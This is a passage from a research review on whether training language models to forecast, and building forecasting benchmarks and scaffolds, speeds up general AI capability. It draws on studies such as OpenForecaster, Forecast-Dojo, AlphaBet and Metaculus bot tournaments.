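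Even a clearly positive partial correlation wouldn't prove that forecasting is a separate skill, because the ECI doesn't measure capability perfectly. For example, two forecasting benchmarks might reflect only capability and chance, each correlating with true capability at 0.90, while an index correlates with it at 0.95. The benchmarks would then correlate with each other at 0.81 and with the index at 0.855. Their partial correlation, controlling for the index, would be 0.29 even though they measure no separate skill.

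Most of what the three simulators have in common is also general capability. Models' scores on one simulator correlate with their scores on another at 0.68 to 0.82. After controlling for the ECI, the correlations fall to between 0.14 and 0.43, and every interval again includes zero.

Knowledge of the subject is the best candidate for explaining the remainder. Lee and colleagues gave the models a test of 206 true-or-false statements about how Micropolis works, with a penalty for wrong answers. Models that knew more about the game forecast its ordinary yes-or-no questions better, with a partial correlation of 0.59 after controlling for the ECI. For rare events, the partial correlation was only 0.12. One of the tested models, Claude Fable, drafted the statements and then got the highest score, so the test may favour models like it. Still, knowing how a particular game works can improve forecasts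 without making a model much more capable in general.

### Which way the influence runs

A high correlation could arise because general ability improves forecasting, because forecasting improves general ability, or because something else improves both. The 2024 results are good evidence for the first explanation. Developers choose how much computing power to use for training before the model has forecast anything, so its forecasts can't have affected that choice. ForecastBench tested general models, which forecast better as they got bigger and better at other tasks.

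Training a model to forecast could still improve its general capability. Suppose a company trains its next model on forecasting questions. If the training improves the model's reasoning in general, its forecasting score and its ECI will both rise, and it will stay close to the existing trend. If the training improves only its forecasts, the model will forecast better than others with the same ECI, and the correlation will weaken slightly. But the correlation would also stay high if no company trained its models to forecast, so we can't tell from a correlation of 0.86 whether forecasting practice carries over to other tasks.

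The correlation is relevant to the worry that a benchmark gives developers a target. Ren and colleagues argue that once a benchmark that tracks capability becomes popular, developers will face strong pressure to raise their scores simply by building more capable models. They doubt that asking researchers to compare methods on a single fixed model would prevent this, because later ones have tended to ignore such norms.

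Ren and colleagues also argue that when a safety property rises with capability, it will probably improve without help from safety researchers, who could work on something else. This supports Finnveden's worry that effort spent on forecasting could be wasted.

To find out whether forecasting practice itself makes a model more capable, researchers have to train a model to forecast and then test it on other tasks. They also need to compare it with a copy of the same model given an equal amount of other training, because almost any extra training might help.

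## Does training a model to forecast improve its other abilities?

Training a model to forecast has improved its forecasts and made it better calibrated on unrelated exams. Nobody has yet shown that it makes the model's answers more accurate on anything else. The best evidence comes from OpenForecaster, which was also tested on questions that aren't about the future. Most other teams seem to have tested only forecasting.

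### Training OpenForecaster

Chandak, Goel and colleagues describe each step in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*. They began with 248,321 English-language news articles from June 2023 to April 2025, about three-quarters of them from Forbes and the Hindustan Times. One language model wrote three questions from each article, and a second one checked them. A typical question asks who will become prime minister of Ukraine by a certain date. Most questions did not survive the checks:

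| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Write three questions per article | 744,963 |
| Remove questions that the article doesn't clearly settle | 295,274 |
| Keep only the best question from each article | 157,260 |
| Rewrite or remove questions that give away the answer | 150,500 |
| Remove questions with numerical answers | 62,279 |
| Keep only questions that resolved after 1 January 2024 | 52,183 |

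The team called the final set OpenForesight. Removing leaked answers was essential. More than 40% of the questions that reached this step contained their own answers, although the team had told the question-writing model to avoid this. When the researchers trained a model on 30,000 unfiltered questions, it got worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question. Training on 10,000 fully filtered questions gave better results than training on 30,000 with only the leaks removed.

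The base model was Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba that already reasoned at length before answering. Each question came with up to five news passages, all published at least a month before the question resolved. The model attempted each question eight times, each time giving an answer and a probability that the answer was right. The team then trained it with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that makes a model more likely to reason as it did in the attempts that scored above the group's average, and less likely to reason as it did in the others.

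The final run took about 1,000 GPU-hours on H100s, or roughly five days on a machine with eight of them. Trial runs brought the total to about 20,000 GPU-hours. Generating the training questions cost $2,200.

### The reward

An attempt earned one point for a correct guess, plus a version of the Brier score in which higher is better. If the model gives its guess a probability of *q*, this second part is 2*q* − *q*² for a correct guess and −*q*² for a wrong one. When the true chance of being correct is *p*, the expected value of the second part is 2*pq* − *q*². This reaches its maximum, *p*², when *q* equals *p*, so this score also rewards honest probabilities.

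On its own, this score gives a model little reward for guessing on hard questions. A guess with a 5% chance of being correct earns an average of 0.05² = 0.0025, barely more than not guessing. When the team trained a model on this score alone, it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Adding the point for a correct guess raises the average reward to 0.0525, 21 times as much. With that point included in training, "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers.

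Rewarding only correct guesses caused a different problem. The reward then doesn't depend on the probability the model gives, so it doesn't train the model to give accurate probabilities. The model's Brier score fell below zero, which is worse than the score for giving every guess a probability of zero.

### Better forecasts

The team tested OpenForecaster on 302 questions about events between May and August 2025, based on articles from five news outlets not used in training. OpenForecaster got a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with 15 times as many parameters. It also became more accurate, though some larger models still gave more correct answers. GPT-OSS-120B remained well ahead of OpenForecaster on 449 questions from Metaculus.

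In a smaller trial, after training on 20,000 questions, the model's accuracy on 207 validation questions rose from 19.3% to 22.4%, and its Brier score rose from −0.009 to 0.086. The untrained model would have scored 0.193² = 0.037 if it had given every guess a probability of 19.3%, so about half of the improvement required only a realistic estimate of how often it was right. By the same calculation, the gain in accuracy, six or seven more correct answers, added about 0.013. The rest came from giving correct guesses higher probabilities than wrong ones. The untrained model may already have been able to tell them apart to some extent, but its badly chosen probabilities didn't show this.

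The team also checked whether the model's forecasts for events up to 2028 were consistent with one another. The main text reports improvements of 44% and 19% on two measures of inconsistency, but the figures in the appendix are only 15% and 4%. The trained model was much better at some checks, such as not giving two events together a higher chance than either alone. But it got worse at one of the simplest, that the chances of an event happening and not happening must add up to 100%. Its errors on that check grew by 46% on one measure and 37% on the other, which would be surprising if the training had improved the model's general reasoning.

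### Calibration on unrelated exams

OpenForecaster was better calibrated than the original Qwen3-8B on three tests outside forecasting. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, MMLU-Pro has difficult multiple-choice questions in many subjects, and GPQA-Diamond covers graduate-level science. The tests included no news passages.

This is useful because a developer could, for example, have the model answer "I do not know" whenever its stated probability is below 10%. The abstract of an earlier version of the paper reports that the training reduced hallucinations (confident false statements) on SimpleQA. But a model can make fewer false statements by answering "I do not know" more often, without learning anything new, so the reduction isn't a capability gain by Hendrycks and Mazeika's standard.

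In an appendix, the researchers also compared the models' accuracy on general benchmarks before and after training, but they don't claim a general gain. *Curating the Future*, the version they presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, again says only that the improvement in calibration carries over. The team hoped for general gains, so it would probably have announced a clear rise in accuracy. The lack of such a claim suggests that any changes were small or mixed, although this is much weaker evidence than a test designed to find them.

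Even the gain in calibration may be due mostly to the reward rather than to forecasting. Developers usually train reasoning models by rewarding correct answers, which doesn't encourage calibrated probabilities, but OpenForecaster's reward did. According to a survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), adding a Brier score to rewards for correct answers improves both accuracy and calibration, and researchers have used such rewards on ordinary short-answer questions. Training Qwen3-8B on trivia with the same reward might have improved its calibration on the exams just as much, but the OpenForecaster team doesn't report trying this.

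### Other models trained on outcomes

Several teams have trained larger models in a similar way. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) used questions from the prediction market Polymarket and a larger set written by software. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) generated all its training questions from news archives. The forecasting company Mantic described its own training run in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a March 2026 guest post for Thinking Machines. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to find its own evidence.

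In the table, lower Brier scores are better. Calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies when the forecasts are sorted into ten groups.

| Study | Model | Training questions | Forecasting score before and after | Calibration error before and after | Reported tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues (2025) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 10,000 real, 100,000 generated | Brier 0.215 → 0.190 | 0.089 → 0.062 | Forecasts, simulated bets |
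| *Future-as-Label* | Qwen3-32B | 5,120 | Brier 0.247 → 0.179 on Metaculus questions | 0.218 → 0.104 | Forecasts |
| Thinking Machines (Mantic) | gpt-oss-120b | About 10,000 | Metaculus baseline score 38.6 → 45.8 (higher is better) | Not reported | Forecasts |
| Afifi and colleagues | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 2,113 | Brier 0.254 after training | 0.185 → 0.128 | Forecasts, search habits |

These tests can't show whether the models got better at law or programming, but they do give some idea of what the models learned.

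Much of the improvement was in calibration. The untrained Qwen3-32B had a Brier score of 0.247 on the Metaculus questions, hardly better than always answering 50%. Shifting each group of forecasts so that its average matched how often the events happened would have improved that score without any training. This correction lowers the Brier score by at least the square of the calibration error, which is 0.2175² = 0.047. Training lowered it by 0.068, so the correction would have achieved about 70% of the improvement. This is a slight overestimate, because the calculation uses the same questions to measure the gaps and to correct them. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the same calculation gives about a third.

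Those figures are consistent with some real gain in accuracy. The trained 14-billion-parameter model beat OpenAI's much larger o1, which scored 0.202. Polymarket's prices, at 0.151, were far more accurate than either model.

### Learning from noisy outcomes

A small detail of the training method can cause noise in outcomes to make a model overconfident. Suppose an event has a 90% chance, and a model makes one forecast of 90% and another of 100%. The 100% forecast's Brier score is better by 0.01 if the event happens and worse by 0.19 if it doesn't. The 90% forecast therefore scores better on average, even though it does better only 10% of the time.

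Standard GRPO, however, divides the score differences within each group by their spread. With two forecasts, the better one then gets the same credit whether it scored higher by 0.01 or 0.19. The bolder forecast scores higher nine times in ten, so the model learns to predict 100%. When Turtel and colleagues used the standard method, 39.3% of the forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, only 7.9% were below 10% or above 90%.

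That version also sometimes switched between Chinese and English in the middle of a sentence or left phrases unfinished. Forecasting training had thus made it worse at a general ability, writing coherently. The team added penalties for such gibberish, which made it less common but did not eliminate it.

In an Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2026) tested the effect of noise directly by training three copies of a small model on school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. The first copy received rewards based on the correct answer. For the second, he treated the correct answer as a percentage chance and based the reward on a random outcome drawn with that chance. If the answer was 60, the outcome was 100 with a 60% chance and 0 otherwise. The third copy received rewards only for writing its answer in the right format.

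After 512 examples, the first copy got about 75% of answers right and the third about 67.5%. Copies trained on random outcomes averaged about 65%, so the noisy rewards were slightly worse than no information about the answers. But Levy has since written that using the standard version of GRPO weakens his results. Part of the damage probably came from the push towards extreme answers rather than from noise alone.

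When Levy trained models on the outcomes of real questions, they ended up answering 50% to every question. He had more success training them to predict Polymarket prices. With short news summaries, his trained models, the smallest of which had 1.5 billion parameters, came closer to the market price than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. But with longer summaries, Claude improved much more than they did. Levy thinks the extra information let Claude make more use of its greater underlying ability.

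His models also didn't learn to check their sources, one of the habits that might carry over from forecasting to other work. One summary wrongly stated that a ceasefire between Israel and Iran had broken down and that the market must have resolved "yes". A trained model answered 100%, while the market price was below 1%.

### Learning to search

Gains in searching for and using evidence are more likely to carry over, because so many other tasks need these skills. Mantic's results suggest that evidence matters a great deal. Its model gained seven points from training when the prompts contained research and the model could use Mantic's forecasting tools, but only three without either. A seven-point gain means that encoding the outcomes takes about 0.07 fewer bits per question. The extra gain may have come from learning to weigh evidence, which would help with almost any task, or from learning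 to use Mantic's tools, which is less widely useful. Mantic removed the research and the tools together, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. Mantic also gathered the research before training began, so the model couldn't learn to search.

Afifi and colleagues trained a model to search the web as part of forecasting. The model chose what to look up and which pages to read, and earned a reward based on its final forecast. After training, it finished nearly every question, up from 79%, and its search attempts fell from an average of 3.8 to 2.25 per question. The team describes the drop in searches as learning when not to search. However, the system allowed only three web searches per question, so the earlier average suggests that the untrained model often tried to exceed the limit, and part of the improvement was probably just learning the system's rules.

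The forecasts themselves were poor. The team reports that its model beat every leading model it tested, with a Brier score of 0.254 against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5. But always answering 50% would have scored 0.250, which is better than any of the models. The questions were hard, since the team had removed those on which the market was nearly certain, but the market still scored 0.189.

One published transcript shows how a good score can follow bad research. In June 2026, the trained model had to forecast whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. It searched for his positions in the 2024 campaign and listed what he might do "if elected" as an uncertainty. It then forecast 20%, and no meeting took place, so its Brier score was an excellent 0.04. If rewards depend only on outcomes, this forecast earns as much as a 20% reached through good judgement.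 *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* warns that rewarding a model for a single outcome can also teach it to rationalise that outcome.

Better training environments may reduce these problems. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three open models on a new batch of questions every day, using the next day's outcomes. The models had to search the live web before answering, and their accuracy and calibration improved over successive rounds. But some questions were very narrow, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas would fall between 84 and 85°F. Practice on questions like this may teach a model little more than which weather site to check.

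### What training on mathematics suggests

Researchers have studied mathematics training for much longer than forecasting training, and its effects on other abilities are inconsistent. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems and tested them on 18 benchmarks. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Test | Qwen3-14B-Base before and after | Gemma-3-12B-IT before and after |
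|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
| ToolUse (using software tools) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

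Both models improved at mathematics. On science and planning, Qwen improved while Gemma got worse, so if Cheng and colleagues had tested only one model, their conclusion about spillover to those subjects would have depended on which one they chose. On common sense about time and the use of tools, one model also improved while the other got worse. The comparison isn't perfect, because Gemma had already been trained to follow instructions and Qwen had not, so some of Qwen's gains may come from learning how to present an answer.

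The training data matter as well. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) covered six fields, from coding to logic puzzles, and concluded that the effects of reinforcement learning are more specific to each field than researchers had thought. The training method also matters. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compares two versions of one 14-billion-parameter model, one trained to imitate worked solutions and the other trained by reinforcement learning. The first scored 31.7% on following instructions and the second scored 72.0%. A result for OpenForecaster might therefore not hold for a forecaster trained by imitation.

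Cheng and colleagues explain the pattern with a simplified mathematical model. An AI system first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. Training leaves it with the strategies that the training tasks support most, and keeps their relative odds as they were. If *S* is the set of supported strategies and *M* is the set that works on a new task, the chance of choosing one that works becomes

P(*S* and *M*) / P(*S*)

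where both probabilities are those from before training.

Suppose forecasting practice reinforces only two strategies: starting from how often similar things happen, and listing reasons for and against. Before training, the model would have chosen each of them 20% of the time on a difficult diagnosis. If only the first works on this case, training raises the chance of success from 20% to 0.2 / 0.4 = 50%. Now suppose a geometry problem requires drawing an extra line, which the untrained model would have tried 10% of the time. Forecasting practice doesn't reinforce that strategy, so the chance falls to zero. The theory predicts these extremes if training continues to its limit and the model applies the same preferences to the new tasks. Real training stops earlier and has weaker effects.

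The theory fits what happened to Qwen. In 16 attempts at the same question, it used an average of 3.24 different approaches before training and 2.66 afterwards. About 13% of the trained model's answers used an approach that didn't appear in the 16 attempts before training, although these approaches may have been rare before rather than new.

If training a model to forecast works the same way, it should help most with tasks that benefit from the same habits, such as medical diagnosis or judging whether a scientific result will replicate. It might not improve programming ability, and might even reduce it. A single exam, or an average over many exams, might not show either effect.

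### The missing experiment

None of the teams that trained forecasters appears to have published a comparison with copies of the same base model that received an equal amount of other training. Several controls would be useful, because each rules out a different explanation:

| Extra training for the control copy | What it would mean if the forecasting copy did better |
|---|---|
| None | Some kind of extra training helped |
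| More mathematics and coding | Forecasting adds more than training that companies already do |
| Questions about past events, from the same news and with the same reward | Predicting made the difference, rather than the news or the reward |

The comparison with mathematics and coding matters most for the worry about spillover. If forecasting practice raised a model's general score by three points, but the same computing power spent on coding would have raised it by four, a company that switched from coding to forecasting would have slowed its general progress. A company could do both, so researchers should also test a copy of the model that divides its training between the two.

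The tests would have to cover knowledge, reasoning, programming, planning, search and tool use, and report accuracy and calibration separately. They should avoid facts from the news used in training, since a model trained on 2025 news will do better on questions about 2025 without being more intelligent.

The tests would also have to be large. To detect a difference of two percentage points between models that get about 60% right, researchers need around 9,000 questions if the models' mistakes are unrelated, and fewer if the models tend to miss the same questions. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions. Researchers also need to repeat each kind of training several times. In Levy's first two runs of his mathematics experiment, the noisy rewards looked nearly as good as correct answers in one run and nearly useless in the other.

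A small version would be feasible with OpenForecaster's public data and code. Each run would take about 1,000 hours of chip time, so three runs for each of three kinds of training would take about 9,000 hours, less than half of what OpenForecaster used in total.

But the gains in a small model could be larger or smaller than those in a frontier model. Training on OpenForesight raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, which had not been through reinforcement learning for reasoning, by 25 percentage points. The team attributes this partly to Llama's weak starting point. The strongest current models have already had a lot of reinforcement learning for reasoning and forecast well without special training, so they may have less to gain. They could also gain more, though, if they have more useful strategies for the training to bring out. Settling the question would require training a frontier model,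 so in practice an AI company would have to run the experiment or let outsiders run it.

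## Do forecasting tools and benchmarks speed up general progress?

Forecasting tools and benchmarks have probably done little so far to speed up general AI. The most useful parts of a forecasting scaffold are general research tools, but forecasters mostly got them from AI companies. Benchmarks could matter more. Research teams already build systems to rank higher on forecasting leaderboards, and the effect on general progress would be much larger if leading AI companies trained their general models to do the same.

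### Nine months of progress

In May 2026, Metaculus estimated that a good scaffold improves a bot's forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in base models.

The estimate divides the lead of scaffolded bots over a plain bot by the rate at which plain bots improve. In Metaculus's fall 2025 tournament, the five best scaffolded bots led by 5 to 11 points per question. The scale is logarithmic, like the one for bots against Pros, so on a yes-or-no question a lead of 8 points means giving the actual outcome a probability about 8% higher. Plain bots gain about 0.9 points a month as new models come out, so a lead of 8 points, the middle of the range, equals about nine months of progress. The full range is about six to twelve months.

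Nine months is too high for a typical scaffold, because Metaculus looked at the five best of 134 bots, and some of those were probably lucky. In spring 2026, the 95% confidence interval for a top-ten bot's average score was about 8.5 points wide, as large as the lead. Metaculus's best plain bot finished 18th of 173 that season, behind 17 bots from outside makers and ahead of 94 others, some of which ranked low only because they skipped questions. Nine months may be too low for the best scaffolds, as several people in the field told Alexander when he was writing *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, but his own later figure, in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, is about six months.

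A scaffold also needs a strong model. Metaculus's *FutureEval* adds that the nine months come "only on top of the right model". In the first quarter of 2025, when 34 outside bot makers competed, Metaculus's own plain bot won because it ran o1, then one of OpenAI's best models. By the fall, most makers were using leading models. *FutureEval Forecasting Bot-Maker Survey* (grace_mclain, 2026), which summarizes that season's survey, concluded that scaffolding makes a much larger difference once everyone uses a leading model.

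### Which parts are specific to forecasting

Most functions of a forecasting scaffold, such as searching and checking sources, running subagents and averaging answers, would be useful in any research agent. The parts specific to forecasting, such as looking up prediction markets on similar questions and adjusting the final probability, are smaller.

After the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus asked bot makers what their bots did and correlated 33 features with the bots' scores. Here are some of them, with a rough judgement of how general each one is:

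| Feature | Useful to other research agents? | Correlation with score |
|---|---|---|
| Checks similar questions and markets | Rarely | 0.34 |
| Scrapes web pages | Yes | 0.33 |
| Researches subquestions | Yes | 0.24 |
| Uses more research sources | Yes | 0.19 |
| Estimates base rates explicitly | Sometimes | 0.02 |
| Caps very high and low probabilities | Rarely | −0.03 |
| Has a model criticise the forecast | Yes | −0.07 |
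| Averages several forecasts | Yes | −0.19 |
| Pushes probabilities towards 0 or 1 | Rarely | −0.30 |

None of the correlations is statistically significant after Metaculus corrects for the number of tests. The highest correlation, 0.42, was for using GPT-5.4 as the final model, which isn't a feature of the scaffold. The figure for averaging is especially hard to interpret because Metaculus had listed averaging among the best practices a year earlier, and most strong bots now do it.

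Still, the survey slightly supports the view that research matters more than adjusting probabilities, and Metaculus advises bot makers to concentrate on research. This makes it hard to keep scaffold improvements specific to forecasting, because better research also helps other agents.

Market prices are the main exception, because comparing forecasts with them would be useless to an agent that writes software. On ForecastBench, the start-up Cassi had its system reconsider any forecast that differed a lot from the market price. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, this step improved the system's Brier score by nearly 0.01. The best models had improved by 0.015 over the previous year, so this step equalled almost eight months of progress.

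General tools speed up AI progress only if AI companies lack them, and these companies already have them. The winning bot in spring 2026, GreeneiBot2, got its research from the news service AskNews, the search company Perplexity and GPT-5's web search, according to its maker. Its own code combined the results, built probability distributions for numerical questions and checked that forecasts fitted Metaculus's rules. Seven of the top ten bot makers were hobbyists. If hobbyists can build a leading system largely from commercial products, AI companies probably have little to learn from it.

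xAI got a similar result with hardly any scaffold. For ForecastBench, it gave an early version of Grok 4.20 the question and Grok's standard tools for searching and running code, then averaged eight forecasts. The result tied with Cassi's much more elaborate system, which wrote subquestions, filtered articles and combined forecasts from two OpenAI models. The two entries used different models, so the tie doesn't measure what Cassi's scaffold added. It does show that a large company could match a specialist with tools it already had.

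### Why a scaffold's lead expires

If a team builds a leading bot and then stops updating it, plain bots will catch up in about nine months as new models come out.

The team can avoid this by moving its scaffold to each new model. Its lead then lasts as long as the scaffold does something the new model can't do alone. Developers now train general models to search, use tools and check their own work, so each generation can do some of what the scaffold did.

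Recent tournaments don't show this happening yet. Metaculus's best plain bot came 2nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, 14th of 134 in fall 2025 and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. Metaculus thinks models have become better at using scaffolds. But the number of bots also grew, and the plain bot finished just outside the top 10% in each of the last two tournaments, so its decline seems to have happened in 2025 and may have stopped.

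This weakens the Autocast team's 2022 suggestion to limit spillover by improving the scaffold rather than the base model. If the scaffold's lead lasts less than a year, so do its benefits, unless someone keeps rebuilding it. A short-lived benefit could still be worthwhile if an important decision falls within those months.

The suggestion also has a loophole, because an agent can learn without any change to its model. *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026) describes Milkyway, an agent that improves by reusing information stored outside the model. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) presents a similar aim as a step towards "recursive self-improvement". Its system, Branchus, runs on the open model GLM-5.1 and ranked first on the FutureX leaderboard on 17 August 2026. It averaged 53.59, compared with 44.30 for GPT-5.4 with a search tool, though the two averages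 cover different numbers of weeks. Neither system changes the model's representations, but a good method for learning from experience would help almost any agent, so it could spread well beyond forecasting.

### From benchmark to training ground

Training on a live benchmark is slow because outcomes take days or months to arrive. Replaying past events avoids this wait. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) introduced 1,568 resolved Polymarket questions and 18.8 million dated news articles.

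An agent visits each question on three to ten past dates. The number is roughly the square root of the number of days available. On each date, the agent can search and read only articles dated up to then, and it can run code. It then gives a probability for every possible outcome and gets a score immediately. Researchers can repeat the same day as often as they like.

The team set aside 1,338 questions for training and tested models on 230 later ones, which opened and closed between March and May 2026. Two of the nine earlier benchmarks that the team compared with its own, including Autocast, already had separate training and test questions.

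Forecast-Dojo adds up the squared errors for all outcomes, so its Brier scores are higher than those for ordinary yes-or-no forecasts. Giving every outcome the same probability scores 0.771 on average. Forecast-Dojo tested 12 general models, and all forecast better with research tools than without. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.546, which is worse than the market prices' score of 0.498.

In a first trial of training, the team trained a small Qwen model to imitate the research of a larger one. Its score improved from 0.924 to 0.749, and it used its tools 3.7 times per forecast instead of 1.4. But the untrained model was much worse than giving every outcome the same probability, and training made it only slightly better than that.

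The next project went further. In October 2026, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, used reinforcement learning to train GLM-4.5-Air, an open general model, on 1,028 of the training questions. The model did its own research on each date, and its reward depended on its Brier score. The team tested it on Forecast-Dojo and on multiple-choice questions from FutureX:

| Model | Forecast-Dojo: Brier score | Forecast-Dojo: accuracy | FutureX: Brier score | FutureX: accuracy |
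|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air before training | 0.731 | 41.6% | 0.612 | 51.3% |
| Trained on one date per question | 0.668 | 47.2% | 0.540 | 53.2% |
| Trained on several dates per question | 0.626 | 50.5% | 0.528 | 57.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, for comparison | 0.624 | 50.0% | 0.497 | 58.9% |

The team also tested whether the model had learned to find better evidence or to make better use of it. They saved the articles the model found before and after training, and gave each set to several models that couldn't search. With its own articles, the untrained model scored 0.702 and the trained one 0.628, a difference of 0.074. About a fifth of this came from finding better articles. Nearly half remained when neither model had any articles, so it came from using existing knowledge better or giving more sensible probabilities. The rest, about a third, came from making better use of the articles.

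GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also forecast slightly better with the trained model's articles. The model had therefore learned to find evidence useful to other models, a skill many research agents need. Both test sets consisted of forecasting questions, so it is unknown whether the model would also find better evidence for a doctor. A stronger general model could also make up for the lack of training. Terra scored 0.623 with the untrained model's articles, slightly better than the trained model did with its own.

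AlphaBet used Forecast-Dojo for training about a month after the benchmark appeared, and Ye did that work during an internship at Amazon, which develops general models. This is a plausible path for spillover. But Ye was the first author of both papers, so AlphaBet doesn't show that outside developers have adopted the benchmark. The team also trained a public model rather than one of Amazon's.

Other forecasting tools have mostly contributed to further forecasting research. For example, *FutureSim* (2026), another environment that replays the news, generates its questions with a refined version of OpenForecaster's method.

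### Benchmarks as targets

FutureX publishes new questions every week and ranks the systems that answer them. Several teams have treated the ranking as a goal. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) describes a system that entered four weekly rounds in a row and was first overall in June. Branchus led in August. The system in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) entered three rounds in September, a few days after two versions of it were submitted to ForecastBench.

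Some of these teams might have built forecasters without a leaderboard, but they would have had less reason to keep raising the same score. But they mostly built agents on top of existing general models, so their success does little to make the next general model more capable.

There is less evidence about the leading AI companies. xAI has shown the most interest in forecasting. *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (Axios, 2025) reports that the company used the launch to show the model solving an advanced mathematics problem and giving the Dodgers a 21.6% chance of winning baseball's next World Series. A few months later, xAI entered ForecastBench. Google DeepMind has entered it too. By contrast, ByteDance's *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) gives more than 25 examples of benchmarks the company uses to test agents, from programming to web research, and none is for forecasting.

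A company can also enter a benchmark without training for it. xAI's entry used an unfinished general model with standard tools, and the institute's description doesn't suggest that xAI had trained it to forecast. But companies keep most of their training data secret, so outsiders might not know if xAI had.

Comparing a model's forecasting performance with its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would reveal such training only if the training improved forecasting and little else. A more direct sign would be a company reporting forecasting scores with each new model, as companies do for mathematics and programming.

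### What companies would have done anyway

AI companies already have strong reasons to improve search, reasoning and agents, which are the parts of forecasting most likely to be useful elsewhere.

Researchers with different goals can arrive at the same improvement to reinforcement learning. Forecasting teams stopped dividing rewards by their spread, which reduced overconfidence. Ye and colleagues note that the same change appears in Dr. GRPO, a 2025 method for training reasoning models. A company interested only in reasoning could have learned of the change there.

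A rough calculation helps to show how large the total effect might be. Suppose that forecasting research makes up a certain share of all the effort that goes into AI research, and that a certain fraction of it is as useful to general AI as ordinary AI research. Multiplying the two gives the amount by which a year of forecasting research speeds up general progress:

time gained per year = share of total effort × fraction that transfers × one year

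The inputs in this table are invented for illustration:

| Illustrative case | Share of effort | Fraction that transfers | Time gained per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent researchers, little transfer | 0.1% | 10% | 53 minutes |
| Independent researchers, full transfer | 0.1% | 100% | 9 hours |
| Companies join in, little transfer | 5% | 10% | 2 days |
| Companies join in, half transfers | 5% | 50% | 9 days |

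The share of effort matters most because it could grow fifty-fold if large companies started training their models to forecast, whereas the transfer fraction can't go above 100%. Even if everything independent researchers learned were useful to general AI, their work would bring progress forward by only nine hours a year.

Metaculus offers $50,000 in prizes three times a year, or $150,000 a year in total. If the world spent $20 billion a year on AI research, 0.1% of that would be $20 million, more than 130 times the prize money. Prizes pay for only a small part of the work, but 0.1% is probably not far too low for independent researchers.

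The estimates for cases in which companies join in are upper limits, because the companies would otherwise have spent the same effort on something else. If 5% of their effort moved from programming to forecasting, and half of the work in either field carried over to general AI, the net gain would be zero. If programming carried over better, the switch would slow general progress. Independent researchers would also be only partly responsible for any speedup, since a company might have started training on forecasts without them.

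The calculation could be far too low if forecasting researchers made an unusually valuable discovery. Their transferable work would have to be about 800 times as productive as average AI research to turn the 53 minutes in the first case into a month. A single idea can be that valuable, especially if it shows companies how to train agents on a new, nearly unlimited supply of questions. Replaying the news is the best candidate so far. It lets agents practise research on real events and get an immediate score, and Forecast-Dojo's code and data are public.

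## Limiting a benchmark to one field

The simplest way to follow the Center for AI Safety's 2024 call for forecasting-specific datasets is to ask about only one field, such as armed conflict or medicine. This probably reduces spillover, but hardly anyone has checked. Teams that trained models to forecast share prices and clinical events report no tests in other fields. The choice of field also matters because a benchmark on the results of AI experiments could speed up AI research directly.

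### What a builder can narrow

The case for limiting a benchmark to one field rests on the assumption that narrow questions mostly reward knowledge that is useless elsewhere. Suppose violence gets worse in 30% of months in one country and 10% of months in another. A forecaster who knows only the average, 20%, can expect a Brier score of 0.16 across the two countries. One who knows each country's own rate can expect (0.21 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.15. The improvement comes entirely from knowing two numbers that don't help with law or programming.

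Getting below 0.15 takes more general skills, such as weighing conflicting reports about which months look dangerous. How well a narrow benchmark limits spillover therefore depends on what its builder narrows:

| What the builder narrows | Example | What could still spread |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Ask only whether violence will rise in certain countries | The search and reasoning skills that a general model uses to answer |
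| Inputs | Supply past death counts but no news or web search | Skill at interpreting evidence, and new training methods |
| Model | Accept only statistical models fitted to the field's data | Very little |
| Intended user | Give the system only to aid agencies | Anything the builder publishes |

Most single-field studies of language models narrow only the questions.

### Conflict and international events

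*MIRAI* (Ye, Hu et al., 2024) tested AI agents on 705 questions about dealings between countries in November 2023. An agent might have to predict how Australia would act towards China on a given day, for example by criticising it or announcing a visit. The agents could search news articles and GDELT, a database of events extracted from the world's news.

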